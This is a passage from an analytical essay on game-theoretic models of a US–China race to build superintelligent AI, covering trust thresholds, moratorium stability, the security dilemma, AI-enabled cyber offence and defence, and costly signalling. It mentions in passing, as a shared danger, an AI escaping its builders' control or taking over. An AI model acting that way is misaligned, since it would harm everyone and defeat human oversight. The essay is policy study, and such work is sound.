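The first number in each cell is usually the payoff to the player named on the left. On that reading, a state facing a racer gets 2 by holding back and only 1 by racing. Restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and neither side would need to trust the other. But according to the paper's text, if one side races, the other does better to race too. Swapping the two numbers in each mixed cell makes the table match the text. R is then 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, and the trust threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or 1/9.

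With a threshold of about 11 per cent, verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, as Katzke and Futerman conclude. But the numbers are only illustrative. The threshold is this low because mutual racing scores barely higher in the table than being left behind, and mutual restraint scores far higher than both.

Another example in the same paper leads to a very different figure. In it, the United States is about to complete an ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own. A state that puts survival first will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. It would stop only if it thought the chance of China building ASI was below 10 per cent, which means a trust threshold of 90 per cent.

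If the state counts the two disasters as equally bad, the threshold in this example is 100 per cent minus the risk of its own project. The risks of war and of upheaval at home would add to the 10 per cent, but the total would have to reach 89 per cent for the threshold to fall to 1/9.

Governments may not see subjection to a rival and loss of control of AI as equally bad. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that they see the loss of sovereignty as worse than shared ruin. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, took the opposite view of the first atomic test, which some feared might burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Suppose that China's project also carries a 10 per cent risk of loss of control. If subjection is twice as bad as losing control, the threshold rises from 90 to 95 per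 cent. If losing control is ten times as bad as subjection, the threshold falls to 47 per cent.

The example also assumes that a rival holding back now will never build ASI. If the United States saw a 15 per cent chance that China would hold back now but secretly build ASI later, waiting would be riskier than going ahead. The United States would then race whatever China did today, even if the United States cared only about safety.

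These figures strongly affect how good verification has to be. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, looks for signs of racing and finds none. If its methods would catch a racer three times in four, it can be 80 per cent sure that the rival is holding back. To be 90 per cent sure, it needs methods that would catch a racer eight times in nine. With a threshold of 1/9, it would not have needed to look. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could rely on binding promises instead, because no realistic penalty would matter much when survival is at stake.

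### The gain from racing and the shared danger

RAND's payoffs make it possible to say what the threshold depends on. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate it, but it follows from their table. With G again standing for the gain from racing, the table gives P − S = G and R − T = c − G, so the formula for the trust threshold reduces to

**p\* = G / c**

whenever c is larger than G. With G at 16 and c at 20, this gives the familiar 80 per cent. If c is 32, a state has to be 50 per cent sure of its rival, and if c is 160, only 10 per cent.

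The trust a state needs therefore depends on how many times larger the shared danger is than the gain from racing, and a danger only slightly larger than the gain still requires a lot of trust. For the required trust to fall to 10 per cent in this example, a state that thinks racing adds a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe has to count the catastrophe as a loss of 800, on a scale where being first is worth 100. If Kreps is right about the dangers of waiting, and each state loses 3 under mutual restraint, the threshold rises from 80 to 94 per cent for c = 20 but hardly changes for c = 160.

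AI Frontiers argues for cooperation on the grounds that the worse the consequences of racing, the more states will tolerate imperfect verification. But this holds only for dangers that the racing state shares, because harm to the state left behind raises G.

A decisive military advantage raises both G and the shared danger. In Aschenbrenner's picture, where G is 80, a shared danger of 160 gives a threshold of 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The internal critique gives good reasons to think that a gain this large makes racing more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the danger grows faster than the gain.

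*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2026, derives the same kind of ratio from different payoffs. If neither side builds ASI, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses. If the side that builds it loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. When both race, each has an even chance of being first.

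The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, Ash wrote, but building AGI and using it are the same act, and the loser gets no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent. The essay argues that that conclusion holds only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

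Just past that point, though, restraint still requires almost complete trust. With the essay's payoffs, the minimum confidence each side needs that the other will hold back is the expected value of a controlled win divided by the expected cost of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its chance is 11 per cent, each side has to be 90 per cent sure. If the chance is 20 per cent, each side has to be 44 per cent sure.

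The essay is right that however bad losing would be, it can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races against a restrained rival can't lose to it. But the worse losing is, the higher the threshold. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

### If the prize is smaller than it looks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but they question the decisive advantage as well. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter, so the thresholds in the last column are illustrative.

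| | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none high enough |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none high enough |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The first change reflects several dangers, including a takeover by AI, misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better technical methods for making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first of these. Speed also makes safety research harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower only the payoff for mutual racing at this step, so racing remains dominant. But a state racing alone would face most of these dangers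 too, so they could have lowered T as well.

They lower T at the next step for a different reason. Advanced AI might dominate today's AI without dominating a rival's system that is only slightly behind. The winner would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep. In 2025, they put the security of AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the highest level protects against the best-resourced foreign states. A rival that couldn't steal the technology might sabotage it. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of weapons, which AI cannot produce quickly without better robots.

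AI that improved itself rapidly might still give one state a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such self-improvement would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control of the AI.

Doubts about the advantage only lower T to the level of R. A state certain of its rival's restraint would then be indifferent between racing and holding back, but if it had any doubt, it would race. The trust dilemma appears only at the last step, where R rises to 5 because cooperation brings its own benefits, such as joint safety research, protection against misuse and a lower risk of war. Readers who doubt those benefits have no reason to accept that step.

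This argument partly conflicts with Katzke and Futerman's. If ASI gives no decisive advantage, states gain less from it, but rivals also have less reason to go to war to stop it, so the shared danger is smaller. Dangers that don't depend on military dominance, such as misuse by terrorists or a gradual loss of control, would remain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state's choice can affect its rival's, because racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. Suppose the payoffs are those in the last row of the table and a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will hold back. If that chance doesn't depend on what the state does, racing is worth 1.6 and restraint 1.5. But if racing would cut the chance to 10 per cent, racing is worth only 1.2, so restraint is the better choice even though 30 per cent is below the threshold. This reasoning holds only if the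 rival can see the state's choice in time to respond.

### How great the danger has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control has to be before a pause becomes stable. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the size of the leader's advantage, and is 0 if the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
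- The cost of uncontrolled ASI is on the same scale and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance, and not the capability gap, decides who wins.

In the model, a state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of losing control if it wins. A state that races goes faster but runs a 15 per cent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If σ is 0.1 and two evenly matched rivals both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one of them races, it wins 82 per cent of the time.

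Write r for the risk of racing. For two level rivals, the model's formulas simplify so that a mutual pause is stable if

**cost ≥ (W / 2r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1**

and each state pauses whatever the other does if

**cost ≥ ((1 − r)W / 2r)(e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1**

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two values are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives the range of costs for each of the model's four "worlds" at three sizes of the leader's advantage.

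| | Level | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption:** both race | below 1.6 | below 2.8 | below 1.4 |
| **Trust:** both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never |
| **Subversion:** only the laggard races | never | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe Harmony:** both pause | above 8.9 | above 4.3 | above 3.6 |

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability, so a laggard that is 0.1 behind can overtake by racing. In this example, the danger needed to stop both states racing is greater when the lead is small than when the states are equal or the lead is large. With a lead of 0.2, the leader still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. The leader may prefer pausing to taking the risk itself, which would leave the laggard free to gamble on catching up.

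Safe Harmony has no counterpart in RAND's model, where a state never gains by holding back while its rival races. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, the state prefers that chance of a safe win to the higher chance of winning it would get by racing.

In the trust world, how much trust a state needs to show restraint varies as much as it does in RAND's model. For evenly matched rivals, the trust needed is 79 per cent if the cost is 2, 48 per cent if it is 3 and 20 per cent if it is 5.

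The results also depend on the other variables. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between level rivals becomes stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because sprinting then adds less to the chance of winning. But if racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the cost has to reach 2.9 before a pause is stable.

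In the model's description, technological uncertainty includes doubt about whether anyone can build ASI at all, but in its formulas one of the two states always succeeds, even if both pause. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban. When W is 1, the state that loses this careful race gets 0, the payoff for complete defeat.

That makes restraint less attractive than it is in *The Manhattan Trap*, where mutual restraint means that nobody builds ASI. If two evenly matched rivals each think subjection and loss of control are equally bad, the cost of uncontrolled ASI in Roussel's model is 0, and both would race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, states with the same fears are in a trust dilemma. States that fear each other may therefore find it easier to agree that nobody will build ASI than to agree that everyone will build it carefully, provided that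 the ban lasts and they don't mind giving up the benefits.

Roussel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They think it may be growing, because governments act on the danger they perceive, and concern about losing control of AI has risen since 2023. They leave for later work the possibility that the two governments see the danger differently.

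### Whether rationality is enough

Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification might play only a small part in trust. If two states with an agreement are both rational, and each knows the other is, each should see that the other has no reason to cheat. They would only have to show that they were reliably rational, and inspections would mainly help establish trust at the start.

In a trust dilemma, rational states may either race or hold back, even though racing is the best choice only if the rival races. Each state chooses the best reply to what it expects the other to do, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. China might race because it expects the United States to race, and it might expect that because it believes the United States expects China to race. This can happen even if both governments are rational, know that the other is rational and prefer mutual restraint.

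Abraham and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the two countries can cooperate in this game only if both settle on the better outcome from the start, and that they will need robust ways to share information and verify their promises.

A signed agreement would help, because each side would know which equilibrium the other claims to have chosen. But a signature would be weak evidence of a state's plans, since a state that meant to race would also have reason to sign. In Katzke and Futerman's table, read to match their text, a racer gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so it would want the rival to trust the agreement.

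A government can also know that its rival is rational without knowing how the rival judges the danger. In the LessWrong essay's payoffs, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. With those payoffs, a government that sees an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that sees a 12 per cent chance is in a trust dilemma. Both can be rational, but only the second could keep the agreement out of self-interest.

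Katzke and Futerman's suggestion is most plausible if the threshold is as low as 1/9. A state would then race only if it was more than 89 per cent sure that its rival was racing, and a government with no reason to expect that would hold back. At a threshold of 80 or 90 per cent, a modest doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to make a state race. Little trust is needed in their example because both governments think the shared danger far exceeds the gain, but rational governments need not believe this.

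## The view that states seeking only safety can still be driven to race

A government that prefers mutual restraint will still race if it expects its rival to race. It is less obvious why the government would expect this of a rival that also wants only to be safe. Scholars of the security dilemma have looked for explanations in the technology and in each side's beliefs about the other.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

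According to Jervis, the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

He measured the advantage in two ways. If a state has to spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, an arms race is likely. If the side that strikes first does better than the side that waits, a crisis is likely to end in war.

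Some military preparations are plainly defensive. A fort cannot cross a border, and Russia's broad railway gauge made it harder for an army to enter or leave the country by train. When states can see such differences, peaceful ones can protect themselves without alarming others, and an aggressor gives warning by what it builds. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

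Together the two variables give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive means look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and gain by striking first | A milder dilemma: each state's build-up alarms the others, but all can be fairly secure at once |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of attack | Doubly safe |

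Jervis thought most of history came closest to the milder dilemma. His nearest example of the doubly dangerous situation is Europe before 1914, when leaders expected a quick attack to win, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. He argued that they would have been in the doubly safe situation if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

General-purpose AI belongs in the top row. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the algorithms that organise supply chains can also coordinate swarms of attack drones. Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about which column it belongs in. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, the situation is doubly dangerous. If it can't, the dilemma is milder, because a state that falls behind will survive. Jervis noted that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before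 choosing. In a trust dilemma, that makes restraint much easier.

Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defence in ordinary ground war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit.

### Flaws in software

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step to either fixing or exploiting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI tools for defence may therefore speed up attacks too, and it treats how to influence the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

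Some of the best evidence on who gains comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds. The number of flaws attackers exploited did not change, so the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped them, but they didn't run short of flaws either.

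This result may not hold once attackers have an equally capable model, since Mythos is also good at attacking networks. Mosk cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

If defence has the advantage only for those who get the best model first, a state that wants only secure software still has a reason to race. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defences and that a country can lose this access. China cannot rely on an American company for protection, so it has to build its own models. To the US government, a Chinese model that finds software flaws to patch them looks the same as one that finds them to attack.

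Researchers disagree about what happens when attackers and defenders have similar AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access 28 per cent of the time. Under a stricter test, in which defenders also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

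*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives a gloomier near-term outlook. AI can produce a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may need days to check it. Defenders who automate only part of their work may not gain much. In one scenario in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), defenders patch fast enough but find flaws too slowly, and attackers overtake them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several reasonable ways to define the balance, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. It recommends asking how AI shifts the balance instead of who is ahead.

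Cyber conflict therefore resembles the milder dilemma for a state with the best models and quick patching, but is closer to the doubly dangerous situation for a state with neither.

### Missile shields and safety research

Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe because it can retaliate against the other's cities. A state that could shield its own cities could strike first without fearing retaliation, so Jervis reversed the usual labels and counted city defences as offensive and submarines carrying nuclear missiles as defensive.

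If AI made missile shields or submarine-hunting effective, rivals would recognise the threat, but attack would have the advantage, which is the bottom-left situation in the table. Jervis thought this situation could easily become unstable, because a state that knows it would never attack is likely to think its rival has no reason to worry.

Fearon expects missile shields to fail because there are other ways to deliver a bomb. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield could not stop. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence will survive, though possibly after another expensive arms buildup.

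AI safety research can both benefit a rival state and threaten it. The United States has an interest in Chinese AI staying under control. But a model that reliably does what its operators want is also a better product and a better weapon. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which companies now use to make chatbots more useful.

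A rival cannot easily tell which purpose such research serves. The research makes the rival safer from accidents but less safe from deliberate attack. The situation resembles the milder dilemma if accidents are the greater worry, and the doubly dangerous one if the rival expects an obedient superintelligence to be used to disarm it.

Other protective measures threaten almost nobody. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller's examples are making AI companies and the wider society more resilient, and getting better at tracing secret cyberattacks to their source. These measures come closest to the doubly safe situation, although resilience can make companies less efficient.

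### What each side thinks the other wants

Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) added beliefs about motives to Jervis's account of technology. Glaser calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than security. A build-up can alarm a rival both by making the rival easier to attack and by making the state that builds look greedy.

A rational rival may take a state's build-up as a sign of greed even though a frightened state would build up too. Glaser, drawing on Kydd, explains that the rival may doubt that the other state is frightened. Suppose Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that Beijing is greedy. A greedy Beijing would certainly race, while a Beijing that wanted only security would race only if it feared the United States. If Washington is sure that Beijing is afraid, learning that Beijing is racing leaves Washington's estimate at 20 per cent. But Washington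 knows that it means no harm and may suppose that Beijing knows this too. If Washington sees only an even chance that Beijing is afraid, the same news raises its estimate to 33 per cent.

A state that thinks its rival is greedy may also benefit from weakening it, and so may prefer to race even if the rival holds back. This turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists told Glaser that payoffs should not depend on the type of opponent, and he accepted that a better treatment would need a game with several periods.

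*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state, which is to strengthen one's military advantages and show resolve. But the same steps can frighten an insecure state into arming. Some states are both greedy and insecure, and in an earlier article Glaser allows that restraint towards them can still be worthwhile if it calms them more than it weakens one's own defences.

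Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think that prudent states have to assume the worst about their rivals, because no higher authority will protect them if they misjudge one. On this view, fear can keep two states from cooperating even when both want only security. Defensive realists, such as Glaser, reply that a state that has learned nothing new about its rival has no grounds to change its estimate, and that assuming the worst leads to needlessly provocative policies.

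Assuming the worst means setting p, the chance that the rival will show restraint, to zero. Restraint is then never worthwhile in a trust dilemma. If p is really 80 per cent, the payoffs in the original trust dilemma table make restraint worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so assuming the worst is a mistake. But if exploitation means subjection and S is −4, restraint is worth only 2.4, and a state that weighs the odds will race too. The two schools' advice therefore differs mainly when a state could survive being exploited.

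*The Manhattan Trap* assumes defensive realism. Offensive realists also assume that states want to survive, so the desire for survival alone doesn't determine how a state will treat a rival whose aims it cannot know. Jervis and Glaser both accept that leaders cannot bind their successors and that a peaceful rival may later become greedy. This strengthens the offensive realists' case if a single mistake about superintelligence would be irreversible.

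Even being certain that a rival wants only security may not be enough, because the rival may still attack out of fear. Glaser points out that each side has to know that the other is neither greedy nor afraid of it.

### How a small doubt spreads

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that fail to cooperate although neither doubts the other's motives. The states are slightly unsure whether the technology gives the advantage to attack or defence. If attack has the advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if defence has it, they are in a trust dilemma.

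Imagine a scale on which numbers above zero mean a trust dilemma and all others mean a prisoner's dilemma. One government measures the balance exactly, and the other's estimate may be up to 3 points out. Neither sees the other's number, so each thinks it equally likely to be anywhere within 3 points of its own. In the trust dilemma the payoffs are again 4, 3, 2 and 0, so each government has to be two-thirds sure of the other. The reasoning then goes like this:

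1. A government with an estimate below −3 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.
2. A government with an estimate of −2.5 knows that its rival's lies between −5.5 and 0.5. There is a 42 per cent chance that it is below −3, in which case the rival races. The chance of restraint is therefore at most 58 per cent, which is too low. The same is true of every estimate below −2.
3. Both governments can work this out, so each knows that a rival with an estimate below −2 will race. At −1.5, there is again a 42 per cent chance that the rival is in that range. Every government with an estimate below −1 therefore races.
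4. Each further step raises the cut-off by one point, to 0, then 1, then 2, without limit.

Suppose both estimates are 10. Each government is certain that it is in a trust dilemma, that its rival is certain of this, and that its rival knows that it is certain. The cut-off still passes 10 at the fifteenth step, so both race. More accurate estimates do not prevent this, because they only make the steps smaller.

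The chain can start only if there are possible circumstances in which a government would be certain that racing is worthwhile. The governments' estimates must also be private. If both governments saw the same measurement and each knew that the other had seen it, the chain would not start.

The chain also works only if the trust threshold is above one half, which means that mutual racing is risk-dominant. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples the threshold is one third, and both governments can hold back whenever their estimates are favourable enough. But the one-half rule applies only if each government thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher than its own as lower. If each sees a 70 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is lower, the chain works at any threshold above 30 per cent.

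Talking does not help in most of the cases Acharya and Ramsay study. A government that means to race would also like its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to say whatever would persuade it to. However, if both governments can speak and each has only two possible messages, the proof works only for thresholds above 87.5 per cent. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly gestures would often work when talking does not.

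Acharya and Ramsay treat the fifteen-step chain of reasoning, which no cabinet would work through, as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them. Most of the laboratory players in Skyrms's account began by hunting stag, but unlike the states in the model, they knew what game they were playing. Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits 1914, when states were unsure about military technology, better than the late 1930s, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. They say the model shows that offensive realism is logically consistent, but not how often its conditions hold.

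### When the technology is itself a danger

A battleship mainly endangers the people it fires on, but a superintelligence could escape the control of the state that built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies this as the danger that older arms races lacked. This risk gives each state a reason to hold back even if it distrusts its rival, and each can expect the other to have the same reason.

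In RAND's model, with a gain from racing of 16, the trust dilemma begins where the shared cost passes 16. If the two governments are slightly unsure of the cost, doubt can spread from there to higher costs, much as in Acharya and Ramsay's model. But in their model the level of trust needed for restraint stays the same however favourable the estimates are, while in RAND's it falls as the danger grows. It drops below one half when the cost passes 32, and if the estimates are nearly accurate, the doubt stops spreading at about that point. A shared danger slightly larger than the gain would therefore leave both states racing. If the danger were more than twice the gain, mutual restraint would be possible again, though not certain.

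The two governments also have to see roughly the same danger. A government that puts the shared cost at 50 needs to be only 32 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, but it will still race if it thinks the rival very probably puts the cost at 10. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control.

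Once one state is racing to build advanced AI, the risk of catastrophe deters the other from joining only if a second project would increase that risk. Otherwise, the spiral continues as it would with battleships. If a second project would increase the risk, the other state may stay out, which stops the spiral but rewards the state that raced first.

The danger of losing control of AI can also deepen suspicion. In the earlier example, Washington thought there was an even chance that Beijing would race out of fear if it wanted only security. If Washington assumed that Beijing understood the danger, it might put that chance at only one in ten. Seeing Beijing race would then raise Washington's estimate that Beijing was greedy from 20 to 71 per cent, rather than to 33 per cent. But if Beijing raced because it doubted that anyone could lose control of AI, Washington would be mistaking a disagreement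 about the risk for greed.

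## The view that costly gestures can build trust without inspection

If racing can make a frightened state look greedy, holding back at some risk might make it look peaceful, but a greedy state would also like to look peaceful. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd worked out when a gesture can still help others distinguish a peaceful state from a greedy one. He was thinking of Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, and he returned to the theory in his 2005 book on trust.

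### A small risk before a large one

In Kydd's model, each state is either a security seeker, which prefers to return restraint, or an exploiter, which prefers to exploit it. Security seekers have the payoffs of the trust dilemma, and exploiters have those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. A state's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being a security seeker.

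The two states play two rounds, and in each they choose at the same time between restraint and racing. After the first round, each sees what the other did. If the first round matters less than the second, restraint in the first is a gesture that the rival can exploit only for a limited gain.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with payoffs that are easy to work with. Multiplied by three, they are:

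| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Exploiter** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A security seeker with these payoffs has a trust threshold of 1/2, so if trust were only 1/3, two security seekers would both race in a single-round game.

Now add a first round that is k times as important as the second, and suppose that each state takes restraint in it as proof that its rival is a security seeker. Compared with racing in the first round, the gesture has these effects:

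- If the rival is a security seeker, a fellow security seeker gains k at once (3k instead of 2k) and 2 later, because the rival now cooperates in the second round. An exploiter gives up k at once but also gains 2 later, by exploiting a rival that trusts it.
- If the rival is an exploiter, either type loses k and gains nothing later.

If there is a one-in-three chance that the other state is a security seeker, the gesture is worth (2 − k)/3 to a security seeker and (2 − 3k)/3 to an exploiter.

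| Size of the first round (k) | Value to a security seeker | Value to an exploiter | Who makes the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.57 | +0.37 | both, so it proves little |
| 1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | only security seekers |
| 3 | −0.33 | −2.33 | neither |

In equilibrium, exploiters make the smallest gesture only some of the time, so it carries a little information. If they always made it, trust would stay at 1/3 and nobody would cooperate afterwards. The middle gesture is a costly signal that only a security seeker would send, so it lets two security seekers recognise each other and cooperate in the second round. The largest gesture is too dangerous even for security seekers.

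Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy states must be "more willing to take risks to attain mutual cooperation" than untrustworthy ones. The example meets this condition because both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but the untrustworthy type also gives up a chance to exploit the rival.

Kydd concluded that two security seekers can reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first, as long as they start small enough. In the example, when trust, t, is below one half, the gestures that separate the types lie between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t). This range is 0.67 to 2 when t is 1/3, but only 0.2 to 0.25 when t is 0.1. A suitable gesture always exists, but two very suspicious governments would have to judge its size almost exactly.

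In another equilibrium, everyone races in both rounds, whatever the stakes. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to cooperate. It is harder to dismiss for governments with no history of costly gestures, because restraint reassures a rival only if the rival recognises it as a gesture.

### What happened when students played it

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. In each of 18 sessions, the players played the game 24 to 43 times with randomly chosen partners. They knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, which paid up to a dollar. Between rounds, each player guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

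The gestures worked as Kydd predicted, but their effect was weaker. Security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the gestures when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Players also drew stronger conclusions from riskier gestures. But security seekers made gestures less often as the risk rose, so pairs of them cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

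Even then, pairs of security seekers often failed to cooperate. Their rate of cooperation peaked at just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust taken together, and at 54 per cent when trust was high. The model predicts 100 per cent in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When trust was low, pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes, so initial distrust did much more harm than Kydd's conclusion suggests.

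Excessive caution seems to explain much of the shortfall. In situations where a rational security seeker would have made the gesture, players declined 43 per cent of the time. This cost them money. When trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6, players who showed restraint in that round earned an average of 91 cents, while those who raced earned 65. The cautious players also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for those who made the gesture. Yoder and Haynes think offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may still describe how some people behave.

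Unlike governments, the students knew the payoffs, the exact odds and the size of the gesture, and every partner could see what they did. If reassurance often fails under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work better between governments, which have to guess at all of this. But officials may reason more carefully than students, and Yoder and Haynes mention an earlier experiment in which military officers chose differently from undergraduates. The stakes were also tiny, as in the experiments Skyrms describes. A student who trusted the wrong partner lost at most a dollar compared with racing throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence that riskier gestures are more convincing than it is of how often they would work for governments.

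### When words are enough

Talking does not usually help in Acharya and Ramsay's model, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found that it can sometimes prevent an arms race.

In their model, two governments decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses 2, and one that builds alone gets 0.01 minus its cost. Only the 1 per cent of governments with a cost below 0.01 will build regardless of what the rival does. All the others would prefer that neither side built.

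That 1 per cent is enough to start a race. A government facing a 1 per cent risk of being caught unarmed builds if its own cost of building is below about 0.03. So 3 per cent of governments build, which raises the risk to 3 per cent and leads those with costs below 0.07 to build too. The share then rises to 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and at the next step every government builds. Acharya and Ramsay's chain of doubt works in a similar way, except that both governments are unsure about the same technology rather than about each other's costs.

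Now let the governments exchange messages before they choose. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it might seem that all would send the same peaceful message and none would believe it. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which they send different ones. With the numbers above, it works like this:

- About 7 per cent of governments, those with the lowest costs, send a peaceful message and build anyway.
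- About 11 per cent, with slightly higher costs, send an aggressive message.
- The rest send a peaceful message and hold back if they receive one.

If both governments send aggressive messages, neither builds, because a government determined to build would not send an aggressive message. If one sends an aggressive message and the other a peaceful one, both build. The 11 per cent accept this because they care most about knowing what the rival will do.

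Their aggressive messages stop the chain. After two peaceful messages, there is an 8 per cent risk that the rival will build. At that risk, a government with a cost below about 0.17 would build as well, but every peaceful government that hasn't already decided to build has a cost above 0.18.

Both sides are certain to build if they can't exchange messages. If they can, the chance that both build falls to 21 per cent, with a 12 per cent chance that one side deceives the other and arms alone. Baliga and Sjöström show that some deception of this kind is unavoidable in any equilibrium where talk helps. Their historical example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and later broke the agreement.

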